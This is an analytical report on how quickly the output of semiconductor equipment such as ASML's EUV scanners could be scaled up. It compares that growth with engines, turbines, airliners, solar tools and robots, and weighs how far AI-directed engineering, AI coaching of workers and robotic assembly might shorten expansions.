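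The extra output would be small for a while. Chinese toolmakers' $10.8 billion of sales in 2025 were at most 9% of the world's wafer fab equipment sales. If they kept growing by 46% a year while everyone else grew by 30%, after five years the world would have only about 7% more equipment output than if they had also grown by 30%. Fabs would also need scanners to go with the extra etchers, and almost all the scanners would still come from ASML, Nikon and Canon.

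China's record is weak evidence of how fast EUV output could grow. China has had to invent a machine without access to the best optics, whereas ASML already has the design, suppliers and trained crews and needs to build more of the same. Neither SMEE's slow progress nor AMEC's fast growth therefore shows whether extra money would raise ASML's output. China's record does suggest that chipmakers in a takeoff couldn't count on having a second EUV supplier within a few years.

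## How fast have other complex capital goods been ramped up?

Manufacturers of goods as intricate as chipmaking tools have mostly raised their output by 8–21% a year, except in the first years of a new model. ASML plans to raise its output of standard EUV scanners by 36% a year. Some manufacturers have more than doubled output year after year, but most of them made simpler goods, took over another industry's factories, or started from almost nothing.

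### What makes a fair comparison

A product is a good comparison for a chipmaking tool if it has tight tolerances and many parts that only one or two firms can make, sells in small numbers at a high price, and has customers who test each new production line before relying on it. These traits slow a ramp in both cases. Small volumes make it hard to justify much automation, and a high price means that every half-built unit ties up a lot of money.

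Jet engines, gas turbines and airliners fit this description well. Solar-cell equipment does some of the same jobs as chipmaking tools, but to much looser tolerances. Wartime tanks and shells fit badly, but they show what manufacturers can do when demand and money are almost unlimited.

### The LEAP jet engine

CFM International, a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran, builds the LEAP engine, which powers every Boeing 737 MAX and most new aircraft in the Airbus A320 family. The order totals in 50SKYSHADES's *CFM logs more than 3300 orders in 2018* imply a list price of about $14 million an engine, though airlines usually pay much less.

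The LEAP engine replaced the CFM56. The table combines counts from GE Aviation's *CFM seeing record production 2017* (2017), African Aerospace's *CFM orders surpass 3,300 engines* and Aviation Week's *CFM International*.

| Year | LEAP | Growth factor | CFM56 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 77 | – | 1,693 | 1,770 |
| 2017 | 459 | 6.0 | 1,444 | 1,903 |
| 2018 | 1,118 | 2.4 | 1,044 | 2,162 |
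| 2019 | 1,736 | 1.6 | 391 | 2,127 |

CFM's output of LEAP engines grew almost 23-fold in three years, mostly because it was switching production from another engine. Its total engine output grew by only about 11% a year from 2016 to 2018, then fell slightly. ASML's early EUV sales grew quickly for a similar reason.

CFM's switch to the LEAP engine went nearly to plan. CFM aimed for more than 450 LEAPs in 2017 and 1,100 to 1,200 in 2018, and it hit both targets. In 2019 it fell about 4% short of its target of 1,800. CFM had lined up more than one supplier for every critical part, which ASML can't do for its optics.

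CFM expected to make more than 2,000 LEAP jet engines a year by 2020. But regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and the pandemic stopped most air travel in 2020. Deliveries fell from 861 in the first half of 2019 to 399 in the first half of 2021, according to AirInsight. They recovered to 785 in the first half of 2023, then dropped to 664 in the first half of 2024, although airlines wanted more engines.

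By then the problem was the supply of parts. Safran cut its delivery forecast twice in 2024, FlightGlobal (2024) reported. In the first quarter of 2025, a problem at one of Safran's suppliers held LEAP engine deliveries to 319, 13% fewer than a year earlier, according to AirInsight's *First quarter LEAP deliveries up 63 percent to 520 engines*.

Quality problems also used up capacity, because some turbine blades wore out too soon and replacements come from the same foundries as the blades for new engines. By October 2025 a redesigned blade for the Airbus version was in production, and GE Aerospace (2025) expected it to help output. By then, the company's priority suppliers had shipped more than 95% of what they had promised in each of three consecutive quarters.

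CFM delivered 1,802 LEAPs in 2025, up 28%, according to Air Data News' *GE Aerospace delivers 2386 commercial engines in 2025 despite supply chain constraints*. It delivered another 1,565 in the first nine months of 2026, up 26%, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Safran annonce un nouveau bond de son chiffre d'affaires au 3e trimestre* (2026). Safran's full-year forecast, given in CAPA's *Safran CEO confident of meeting expectations for engine deliveries in 2026/27*, implies about 2,100. CFM would then pass its 2020 target six years late, and the total would still be slightly below the 2,162 engines of both types that it delivered in 2018. Safran's chief executive still names forging, casting and materials as weak points, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Safran s'envole avec son moteur phare Leap et muscle ses usines militaires*.

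### Gas turbines

Power companies and data-centre builders ordered 846 gas turbines worldwide in 2025, up from 399 the year before, and large ones now take more than five years to arrive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of them.

GE Vernova sold 54 large turbines in 2025, according to its annual report (*2025 Form 10-K*). That is close to the 48 EUV machines that ASML sold.

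| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 9.5 GW | 20.2 GW | 29.8 GW |
| Sold | 13.8 GW | 11.9 GW | 15.3 GW |
| Large turbines sold | 58 | 48 | 54 |

Turbine orders tripled in two years while sales rose by 11%. The 29% rise in gigawatts sold in 2025 came mostly from bigger turbines, since the number of turbines of all sizes rose by only 8%. ASML's revenue per machine also rose that year.

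GE Vernova plans to raise gas turbine output to an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). The 2026 rate would be 31% above 2025 sales, and growth would then slow to about 11% a year. The company shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, or about 12 GW a year, so the plan required a large increase in the next quarter.

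Like ASML, GE Vernova is increasing output mostly within its existing buildings. It had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories by mid-2026. It also hired nearly 1,000 production workers during 2025, according to Equibles.

The other two companies aren't moving faster. Mitsubishi Heavy plans to spend more than ¥100 billion ($635 million) to double its capacity for large turbines between fiscal 2024 and 2030, or 12% a year, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026). *Iran war adds to AI boom as demand for gas turbines rises* (Steitz, 2026) quotes Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, as saying "We've already done everything we can" to raise output in the short term. The company had already moved to round-the-clock shifts.

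These rates partly reflect manufacturers' choices. Turbine makers are wary of building new production lines because data-centre builders could change their plans, according to pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026). In December 2025 GE Vernova's board raised its share buyback programme to $10 billion, so a lack of cash wasn't holding it back. Turbine makers are also short of precision castings and skilled workers, which they need for repairs as well as for new machines.

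### Airliners

Airliners are another close match, and they depend on the same engine makers. Airbus had 9,310 aircraft on order at the end of September 2026, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026* (2026). That is more than ten years of work at the roughly 870 deliveries it planned for the year. It delivered 547 in the first nine months, 8% more than a year earlier. Airbus first aimed to build 75 A320-family aircraft a month in 2025. It now expects to build 70 to 75 a month by the end of 2027, and it has blamed a shortage of Pratt & Whitney engines for limiting production.

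### Solar-cell equipment in China

Solar-cell factories use machines that deposit films, dope silicon and print metal contacts, so this equipment is distantly related to chipmaking tools. The accounts of S.C New Energy and Maxwell, two of the main Chinese suppliers, show how fast the companies grew.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.C New Energy | ¥1.5bn | ¥4.0bn | ¥6.0bn | ¥8.7bn | ¥18.9bn | 53% |
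| Maxwell | ¥0.8bn | ¥2.3bn | ¥4.1bn | ¥8.1bn | ¥9.8bn | 52% |

This measures revenue rather than the number of machines, and it lags behind orders, as the sales of Chinese chip toolmakers do. S.C New Energy's sales more than doubled in 2024, when cell makers were already losing money, because it was recording revenue from machines ordered earlier.

The growth was possible because solar cells don't have to be made as precisely as advanced chips. Their features are thousands of times larger, and a cell with a small flaw still makes electricity. Cell makers were also replacing whole production lines to adopt a more efficient design, so the equipment companies sold many copies of a few machines.

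China installed 111 GW of solar panels in the first nine months of 2026, down 54% from a year earlier, according to pv magazine Deutschland's *Chinas Photovoltaik-Zubau sinkt in den ersten drei Quartalen 2026 um 54 Prozent* (2026). pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reports that JA Solar, a large cell and panel maker, lost ¥3.6 billion over the same period. Cell and panel makers in that position have little reason to buy new machines.

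### Epoch AI's study of robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how fast manufacturers could expand robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They first estimated current output.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
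| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

They consider the humanoid trend unreliable because it starts from a few hundred robots, which customers mostly bought for research and marketing.

Next they looked at how much sudden demand sped up production in the past. The first two columns of figures below give the factor by which output grew each year before and after the jump in demand. The last column is the second divided by the first.

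| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

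Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. They then apply this range to robots. Quadruped output now grows 2.3-fold a year, so they estimate that it would grow roughly 3- to 5-fold a year after a shock, doubling every five to eight months. They estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones.

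It isn't clear why a shock should multiply the old growth factor. Shell output had been flat, so its ratio only restates that output then grew by 70% a year. The pandemic also allows a test of the rule on toolmakers, though it was a milder shock than a war. ASML's unit sales of lithography systems grew by about 13% a year from 2016 to 2019 and by 20% a year in the three years after 2020, so the growth factor rose from 1.13 to 1.20, a ratio of 1.06. Applying the study's range of ratios to the toolmaking industry's 13–14% growth between recent peaks would give growth of roughly 60% to 150% a year. Even the low end exceeds Lam's 46%, the best single year at any large toolmaker that wasn't recovering from a slump.

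Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is possible in China if budget is not a constraint. In most Western countries, building a new factory takes more than two years, but a company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. The chip toolmaker Lam Research took 15 months to build its Penang factory.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or around 20 buildings the size of Tesla's Texas plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that this would require 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the lines. Most of those jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train people while building the factories.

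The scarcest parts are reducers, the precise gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so current supply would cover 500,000 robots a year. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, would cover the same number. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025, but it assumes nobody else buys any reducers. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would run out next, at 1.25 million robots a year.

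Reducer makers can expand, though. The study forecasts that they will quadruple output by 2030 even without a shock, and estimates that a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with one. According to the study, reducers need micrometre rather than nanometre precision and can be made without cleanrooms.

If the shock came at the end of 2027, when output might be 200,000 humanoids a year, the study estimates that 1.5–3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million is plausible. Scaling up the growth trend alone gave 10–30 million. Taking factories and parts into account therefore cut the estimate by at least half, even though humanoids are much easier to make than scanners. The study assumes that people run the expansion and leaves out any help from the robots.

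### All the cases together

| Product | Period | Output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML standard EUV scanners | 2025–2028, planned | 44 to 110 | 36% |
| Lam Research (revenue) | fiscal 2015–2018 | $5.3bn to $11.1bn | 28% |
| ASML, all lithography systems | 2020–2023 | 258 to 449 | 20% |
| LEAP engines, new model | 2016–2019 | 77 to 1,736 | 182% |
| LEAP engines, after the slump | first halves, 2021–2026 | 399 to 1,030 | 21% |
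| All CFM engines | 2016–2018 | 1,770 to 2,162 | 11% |
| GE Vernova gas turbines | 2025–2030, planned | 15.3 GW to 30 GW | 14% |
| Mitsubishi Heavy large turbines | fiscal 2024–2030, planned | capacity doubles | 12% |
| Airbus airliners | first nine months, 2025–2026 | 507 to 547 | 8% |
| S.C New Energy solar equipment (revenue) | 2018–2024 | ¥1.5bn to ¥18.9bn | 53% |
| Humanoid robots | 2022–2025 trend | 16,000 in 2025 | 300% |
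| Quadruped robots | 2022–2025 trend | 81,000 in 2025 | 130% |
| US tanks | Second World War | – | 347% |
| US fighter planes | Second World War | – | 180% |
| Soviet tanks | Second World War | – | 91% |
| US synthetic rubber | Second World War | from almost nothing | 365% |
| Artillery shells, US and EU | Ukraine war | – | 70% |
| FPV drones | Ukraine war | – | 32% |

Toolmakers have grown at least as fast as the makers of engines, turbines and airliners. That makes toolmakers less likely to be unusually slow or timid, but it doesn't show how fast any of these companies could grow if they had to. CFM lost years to weak demand, and turbine makers are protecting themselves against a bust. No case in the table combines a modern product as complex as a scanner with the kind of demand governments created in wartime.

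### What the fast ramps had

The wartime governments could take over factories. In the US, car plants switched to military vehicles, and the government decided who got steel and workers. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* argues that car plants could switch to robots in the same way. It estimates output by weight. The world builds 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, so switching half that capacity to 80 kg robots would produce more than 800 million robots a year. But car plants don't make reducers, and Denain and Rivière's figure of 500,000 shows how much an estimate by weight leaves out.

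Toolmakers have no industry of that size to take over. The nearest candidates are companies that make solar and display equipment. They could probably build vacuum chambers, frames and some deposition tools, but they couldn't make Zeiss's mirrors.

Simple designs also helped. A shell has few parts, and drone builders in Ukraine began in workshops. Safran has spent about €100 million to multiply its missile engine capacity by four or five. That would be cheap for almost any aircraft engine, but a missile engine has to work only once. Buyers of such goods can also tolerate failures. An army can order more drones if one in ten is faulty, but a chipmaker with a faulty scanner loses wafers and production time.

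Drones and robotic vacuum cleaners also use motors, cameras and batteries that many companies already make in enormous numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the world's camera output. The most important parts of EUV scanners have no such spare capacity, because Zeiss and Trumpf make them mainly for ASML.

Fighter planes are the strongest precedent. They were among the most complicated products of their time, with engines built to tight tolerances, yet American output grew by 180% a year. One method was to give a proven design to a second manufacturer. Packard, a carmaker, agreed in 1940 to build Rolls-Royce's Merlin engine under licence, ran its first one about a year later, and went on to build some 55,000. A toolmaker could likewise license an etcher design to another manufacturer, but a licensee building EUV machines would still have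 to wait for optics from Zeiss.

### The ramps that nobody lists

Few people write about factories that never reached their targets, so lists of past ramps lean towards successes. All six of the study's cases ended with a large rise in output, but they still include failures. In March 2023, for example, the EU promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year but delivered only about half of them on time.

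The choice of years adds to the bias. Growth rates for a surge usually cover the period from the jump in demand to near the peak, which leaves out the slow preparation and the crash. S.C New Energy's growth rate of 53% a year would be lower if the period included the solar slump.

The averages for Airbus and CFM may also understate how fast they could expand output in a steady boom, because for part of the past decade they had too few orders or too few healthy suppliers.

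Plans that companies published in advance are a useful check because nobody could select them by their outcome. CFM's goal of 2,000 LEAP engines a year slipped by six years, much of it because of a crash and a pandemic. Airbus's goal of 75 aircraft a month slipped by at least two years. ASML's 2022 plan for 90 standard EUV machines a year is running about two years late. If its current plan for 110 machines a year also slipped by two years, to 2030, output would grow by 20% a year from 2025 instead of 36%.

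## Could AI-directed engineering shorten tool development and expansion?

AI that did all of a toolmaker's office work ten times faster would probably shorten a factory expansion by about a quarter at most, because the rest of the time goes into building, testing and waiting. AI could save more time by reducing the physical work, for example by finding the right settings for a tool with fewer test wafers, or by redesigning a tool so that technicians can assemble it in fewer weeks. Almost all the published evidence that AI can do this comes from simulations.

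### Thinking, building and waiting

Toolmakers' engineers design new tools, redesign existing ones to make them easier to build, and run expansions. Toolmakers don't publish how the time on each job divides between thinking and physical work, so the shares in the last column are guesses. The time for a redesign is also a guess.

| Job | Time | Mostly thinking | Mostly building, testing or waiting | Share of time spent thinking |
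|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a new tool | 2 years (AMEC's claim) to about 10 (high-NA EUV) | Concept, simulation, drawings, control software | Prototypes, new optics, trials on wafers | 30–50% |
| Redesigning a tool so it is easier to build | 1 to 2 years | Finding parts to merge or drop, new drawings | Sample parts, test tools, proof in a customer's fab | 20–40% |
| Running an expansion | 22 months (etchers) to 41 months (EUV), if cost is no object | Plans, purchasing, training material, fault-finding | Construction, deliveries, first tools, customers' tests | 10–30% |

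ASML shipped its first fully specified high-NA machine in 2025 after nearly a decade of development, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML Gains Over 100% In A Year*. Engineers can calculate the shape of a mirror long before anyone can polish and measure it to the required precision. The EUV light source was late for a similar reason.

Redesign is the engineering task that can most directly reduce physical work. If an engineer replaces ten bolted parts with one casting, technicians have fewer joints to align and check for leaks on every later machine. If such changes cut an EUV scanner's assembly from 22 weeks to 18, the manufacturer could build 22% more machines in the same bays. But every change has to pass qualification, which can take about eight months. Engineers can bundle many changes into one redesign to reduce the rounds of testing, though that makes it harder to find the cause if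 a test fails.

An expansion involves a lot of office work, but much of it runs alongside construction. AI could plausibly help most with fault-finding, because a new line may have to stop while engineers work out why its first tools are failing. An AI system could compare a faulty tool's sensor readings with those of every earlier machine in minutes, though someone would still have to replace the part and rerun the test.

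### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a task helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. Let f be the share of the time that gets faster, and s how many times faster it gets. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If thinking accounts for 30% of a 36-month expansion and AI does that part ten times faster, the 10.8 months of thinking shrink to about 1.1, and the other 25.2 months don't change. The expansion then takes about 26 months, a speed-up of 1.37 times.

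| Share of thinking (f) | Thinking ten times faster | Thinking takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 months | 32 months |
| 20% | 30 months | 29 months |
| 30% | 26 months | 25 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 18 months |
| 70% | 13 months | 11 months |

The share of time spent thinking matters far more than the speed of the AI. If that share is 30%, infinitely fast thinking saves only one month more than thinking ten times faster.

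Only thinking on the critical path counts towards f. Suppose half of the thinking in the example happens while builders are still putting up the factory. Speeding up that half saves no time, so f falls to 15% and the expansion takes 31 months instead of 26.

Speeding up construction can also make AI engineering more valuable, by putting design on the critical path. Suppose a factory takes 18 months to build, while its jigs take six months to design and ten to make. Faster design wouldn't open the factory any sooner. But if construction took only 12 months, the jigs would be ready four months after the building, and AI that cut design time to a couple of weeks would eliminate that delay.

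Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed amount of physical work, but better engineering might remove some of it. If AI also halved eight months of testing on the critical path, the 26 months in the example would fall to 22.

Shorter expansions allow faster growth. Suppose a toolmaker grows by 30% a year by building factories that take 41 months to reach full production. With a speed-up of 1.37, each factory would take 30 months. If the toolmaker kept the same ratio of capacity under construction to existing capacity, it would grow by about 43% a year, and its doubling time would fall from 2.6 years to 1.9.

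### People against algorithms at Lam

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), a study by Lam researchers, is the most careful published comparison of engineers and algorithms on a toolmaker's work. The task was to find a recipe, the combination of pressure, power, gas flows, temperature and other settings that makes an etcher cut the right shape. Engineers typically test around a hundred recipes out of many trillions, and each test on a real wafer costs more than $1,000.

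Real wafers vary too much for a fair contest, so the researchers built a game around a simulated etcher cutting a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. For each recipe, players chose 11 settings and got back six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

Six engineers with PhDs and three people with no relevant experience played. The best engineer, who had more than seven years of experience, met the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent roughly half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

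The researchers then tried three kinds of Bayesian optimisation, in which a program fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. They ran each algorithm 100 times, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. The researchers let one run continue past the expert's total cost, and it met the target at $739,000.

The algorithms did much better when the expert started the search, then gave them the data and a narrower range for each setting. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000, half of what the expert spent alone. Handing over too early left the algorithm without enough guidance, and waiting too long meant paying for tests that no longer helped. Keren Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that the algorithms got lost at the start because they had no map.

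Halving the cost may not have saved much time. The expert working alone spent $105,000 on 84 recipes in 21 batches. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch, so the joint approach's $52,000 could have covered from about 10 to 26 batches, depending on when the expert handed over to them. If a batch takes a day regardless of its size, the joint approach might have been slower than the expert alone.

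The contest also covered only one etching step, and the researchers found the best moment to hand over only by trying several. They expect engineers to find it hard to trust the algorithms' recipes, which changed many settings at once without explanation. But they suggest that algorithms may do best when a process only needs retuning, for example to move it from one tool to another. A toolmaker has to do something similar when it matches tools from a new line to the old ones.

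### What has followed

*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger gain. Its method found an etch recipe in five rounds, compared with at least 20 for Lam's joint approach and 84 for a senior engineer. One of the researchers also worked on the Lam study.

The comparison is loose because Gu and colleagues took the other two figures from the Lam study but tested their own method on a different simulated dataset. The five rounds also leave out the data they used beforehand to train a model of the machine. The engineer's 84 is a count of recipes, which took only 21 rounds.

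Language models might fix the weakness that Kanarik described, because they start with some knowledge of the process. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) asked agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 to tune a simulated atomic layer deposition process by finding gas doses just long enough to coat the surface fully. The agents reported success in all but one run, after about 5 to 26 tests on average.

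Their results varied a lot from run to run, though, and a poor starting guess led them to stop too early. On a slow process, the GPT-5 agents settled on doses that gave, on average, only 86% of full growth. With a better starting guess, they reached 99%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The strongest recent result is for computational lithography, in which engineers distort the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small open-weight language model process manuals, layout tools and a commercial simulator, and had it keep notes on every trial. With ten trials on each of 20 layouts, the model reduced the average worst printing error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on the layer that forms transistor gates, and from 22.1 to 15.7 on the first metal layer. Bayesian optimisation barely reduced these errors,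 to 17.9 and 21.8 nanometres.

Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because the agent could write new rules for particular patterns while Bayesian optimisation could only adjust general settings. The layouts came from an academic design kit for 45-nanometre chips, whose features are far coarser than those of today's AI chips. Even so, the agent did better than the 2023 algorithms at the start of a search, when those algorithms had been weakest.

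These researchers used simulations and did not process any wafers. In a real lab, every trial needs a wafer, time on a tool and a measurement, so AI that needs a tenth as many trials would shorten the critical path. The simulations suggest that AI could achieve this reduction when tuning recipes, but they provide little evidence about building and testing the tools themselves.

### AI inside the toolmakers

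In 2025 ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral, a French AI company, so that it could use Mistral's models in its products and operations. The price was more than two years of the capacity spending ASML planned in 2022. ASML invested again in September 2026, when Mistral raised €3 billion. finanzen.at's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein* (2026) lists ASML among Mistral's large customers.

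Fouquet said in a speech in Antwerp that AI helps ASML's engineers design machines and predict their performance, spots anomalies in manufacturing, analyses production data in customers' fabs, and finds defects that older methods miss (Vels, 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*). These are the company's own claims. Fouquet also admitted that "there is a bottleneck", because nobody had ever built capacity at this scale and speed. If AI is already speeding up ASML's expansion, the company's plan to grow by about 30% a year includes that help.

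Some of the mental work that slows ASML down may be coordination. In January 2026 it announced about 1,700 job cuts, mostly among managers, and its finance chief said the organisation's complexity was taking up too much time. AI could do some of that coordination, though ASML responded by removing layers of management.

TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026) reports that ASML expects the change to take 10 to 15 years. That estimate may cover AI's effect on demand for chips as well as its use in making them.

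Lam plans to spend $3 billion over five years on its research labs, according to Electronics360's *Lam Research to invest $3 billion on R&D lab network* (2026). The labs already run around the clock and support more than a million experiments a year, and Lam expects the money to raise their capacity for physical experiments by more than half. Lam would have less reason to expand the labs if it thought AI would soon replace most experiments. But it may expect AI to suggest so many promising experiments that lab space becomes the limit.

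Since 2021, Applied Materials has sold AIx, a platform that uses sensor data and machine learning to help chipmakers' engineers find recipes. Applied says this speeds up development, but, like ASML, it is describing its own product.

### A Samsung engineer's forecast

An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has tried to estimate how AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed would affect chip production. Over the next two to three years, he thinks, it would raise annual growth in the world's chip output from 7% to 8.4–9.1%, and growth in output of the most advanced chips from 14% to 16.8–18.2%. He doesn't think capable humanoid robots would change these figures much.

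He gives several reasons:

- ASML and its suppliers need time to grind optics and to assemble and calibrate machines.
- Fabs have to run real wafers to learn why chips fail. A change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350. Getting a leading-edge process to work well has historically taken one to two years.
- Some physical processes have their own pace. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment faults appear only after weeks or months of running.
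- Better planning would save only three to six months of the 18 to 38 that a fab takes to build.

In both of his forecasts, growth is 20–30% faster. By Amdahl's formula, if AI that is ten times faster produces a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3, thinking takes up 19–26% of the critical path. That is reasonable for an expansion, although he calls the 20–30% a guess based on his own experience.

His 7% starting point is less useful for toolmaking in 2026, because ASML already plans to grow by about 30% a year. On his estimate, AI would raise that to 36–39%. He also mostly considers AI that does today's work faster, rather than AI that redesigns tools to need less work. Leaving out redesign may make little difference over two or three years, because redesigned tools would still have to be qualified.

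The engineer says he would change his mind if he saw, for example, simulations that predict, without running wafers, how many chips will work, concrete that hardens in hours, or a way to print advanced chips without EUV. His most measurable test is whether AI helps ASML raise its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which is growth of about 75% a year. (He gives the 65 as both a quarterly and a yearly figure, but the yearly one is right.) He would take that growth as a sign that the limits on manufacturing are mostly organisational.

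### The case for a tenfold gain

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, are far more optimistic about what AI could do by directing manual workers. Workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they work. AI could also use the data to improve whole factories and coordinate people across large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace human workers.

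They multiply three gains, which come to 12, and round the result down to about 10.

| Source of gain | Size | Evidence | In toolmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average | Probably smaller for trained crews, larger for recruits |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Firms well above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive | Small at the leading toolmakers, larger at weak suppliers |
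| More manual workers | 2 times | A guess that many office workers would switch to manual work | Possible until factories run out of bays and shifts |

They call the paper a rough research note and raise some of these doubts themselves. They say AI without advanced robots would improve a firm's physical equipment much more slowly than its management. When they estimate how fast factories could produce more factories, they also reduce the combined sixfold gain from better workers and better firms to between twofold and fourfold, because building new factories quickly is hard.

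### Does the tenfold gain apply to toolmaking?

AI coaching would help a toolmaker most during a hiring rush. In the earlier example, ASML enlarged its crews by 40%. Those larger crews would get 17% more done if AI made the recruits fully productive from the start. Experienced technicians have less room to improve, since the studies compare the best workers with average ones, and toolmakers already select and train their crews.

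The threefold gain from better management mostly comes from bringing ordinary firms up to the level of the best. ASML and Lam are already among the best, so they would gain less, though an AI might still run them better than any firm is run today. Small parts makers are more likely to be ordinary firms. Since one late part can hold up a whole machine, bringing the weakest suppliers up to the level of the best could increase tool output more than further improving ASML.

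ASML employs about 44,000 people. If AI took over much of their office work, some could retrain as technicians and fill night and weekend shifts. Once those shifts were full, ASML would need more assembly bays to put additional technicians to work.

Even a tenfold gain in labour wouldn't raise tool output tenfold, because part of the build time doesn't depend on labour. Suppose again that 6 of the 22 weeks it took to build an EUV machine are a fixed minimum. If technicians did the other 16 weeks of work ten times faster, the build would take 7.6 weeks. The same bays would turn out 2.9 times as many machines, or about twice as many as at the 15 to 16 weeks that ASML is already aiming for. To support that doubling, suppliers would also have to deliver twice as many parts, and Zeiss's polishing and measuring machines may have fixed times of their own.

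The Samsung engineer forecasts a growth rate for the next two to three years, while Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time tenfold gain and give no date for it. If AI-directed labour doubled the output of ASML's bays over five years, it would add about 15% a year to the company's growth. Once the gain ran out, further growth would have to come from more factories, better designs or robots.

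## Could robots assemble chipmaking tools?

Robots do little of the assembly of chipmaking tools. Toolmakers build so few copies of each design that programming a robot for one job, and proving that it does the job safely, usually costs more than the wages it saves. Robots that learn general skills could lower that cost. The best robots of 2026 can fit a peg into a hole with 0.02 mm to spare, but a person has to set up the task. In most published tests, the robot fails between one in twenty and one in three attempts.

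### How technicians put a scanner together

An EUV scanner has about 100,000 parts, according to beyondrealtime's *the smallest spot of anything* (2022). Technicians first build them into modules, often in different places. ASML's San Diego factory makes modules for the device that fires tin droplets in the light source, and its factory in Wilton, Connecticut, makes optical parts and other subsystems (Wolff Zatezalo, *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*, 2020). A lithography writer who toured ASML's main EUV factory in 2019 saw technicians assembling the projection optics in one room and the module that holds the mask in another bay.

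The work takes place in very clean air. ASML's Dutch cleanrooms allow ten particles a tenth of a micron across in each cubic metre, and nothing larger. The room where NASA assembled the James Webb Space Telescope allowed 352,000 particles half a micron across in the same volume. Every part therefore needs cleaning before it goes in.

According to an ASML job advertisement, *EF Module Build Assembler*, a module assembler fits the parts, adjusts and aligns them, and checks the module on a special test machine. Another team joins the modules into a scanner, powers it up and hands it to a third team for the long tests. Technicians then take the scanner apart, pack it into about 40 containers and send it to the fab, where engineers rebuild it.

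Toolmakers don't publish the hours that each step takes, so the right-hand column is a judgement based on these descriptions.

| Step | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Suppliers and the toolmaker wash, bake and wrap parts | Waiting |
| Building modules | Technicians bolt parts together and connect cables, hoses and pipes | Hand skill |
| Aligning and testing modules | Technicians adjust parts until the instruments show they are in place | Measurement |
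| Joining modules | Technicians lift, position and connect heavy units | Hand skill |
| Starting up | Technicians find leaks, loose connections and software faults | Measurement and diagnosis |
| Testing the whole tool | The tool pumps down, settles and prints test wafers | Waiting |
| Dismantling and rebuilding | Technicians repeat much of the above in the fab | All three |

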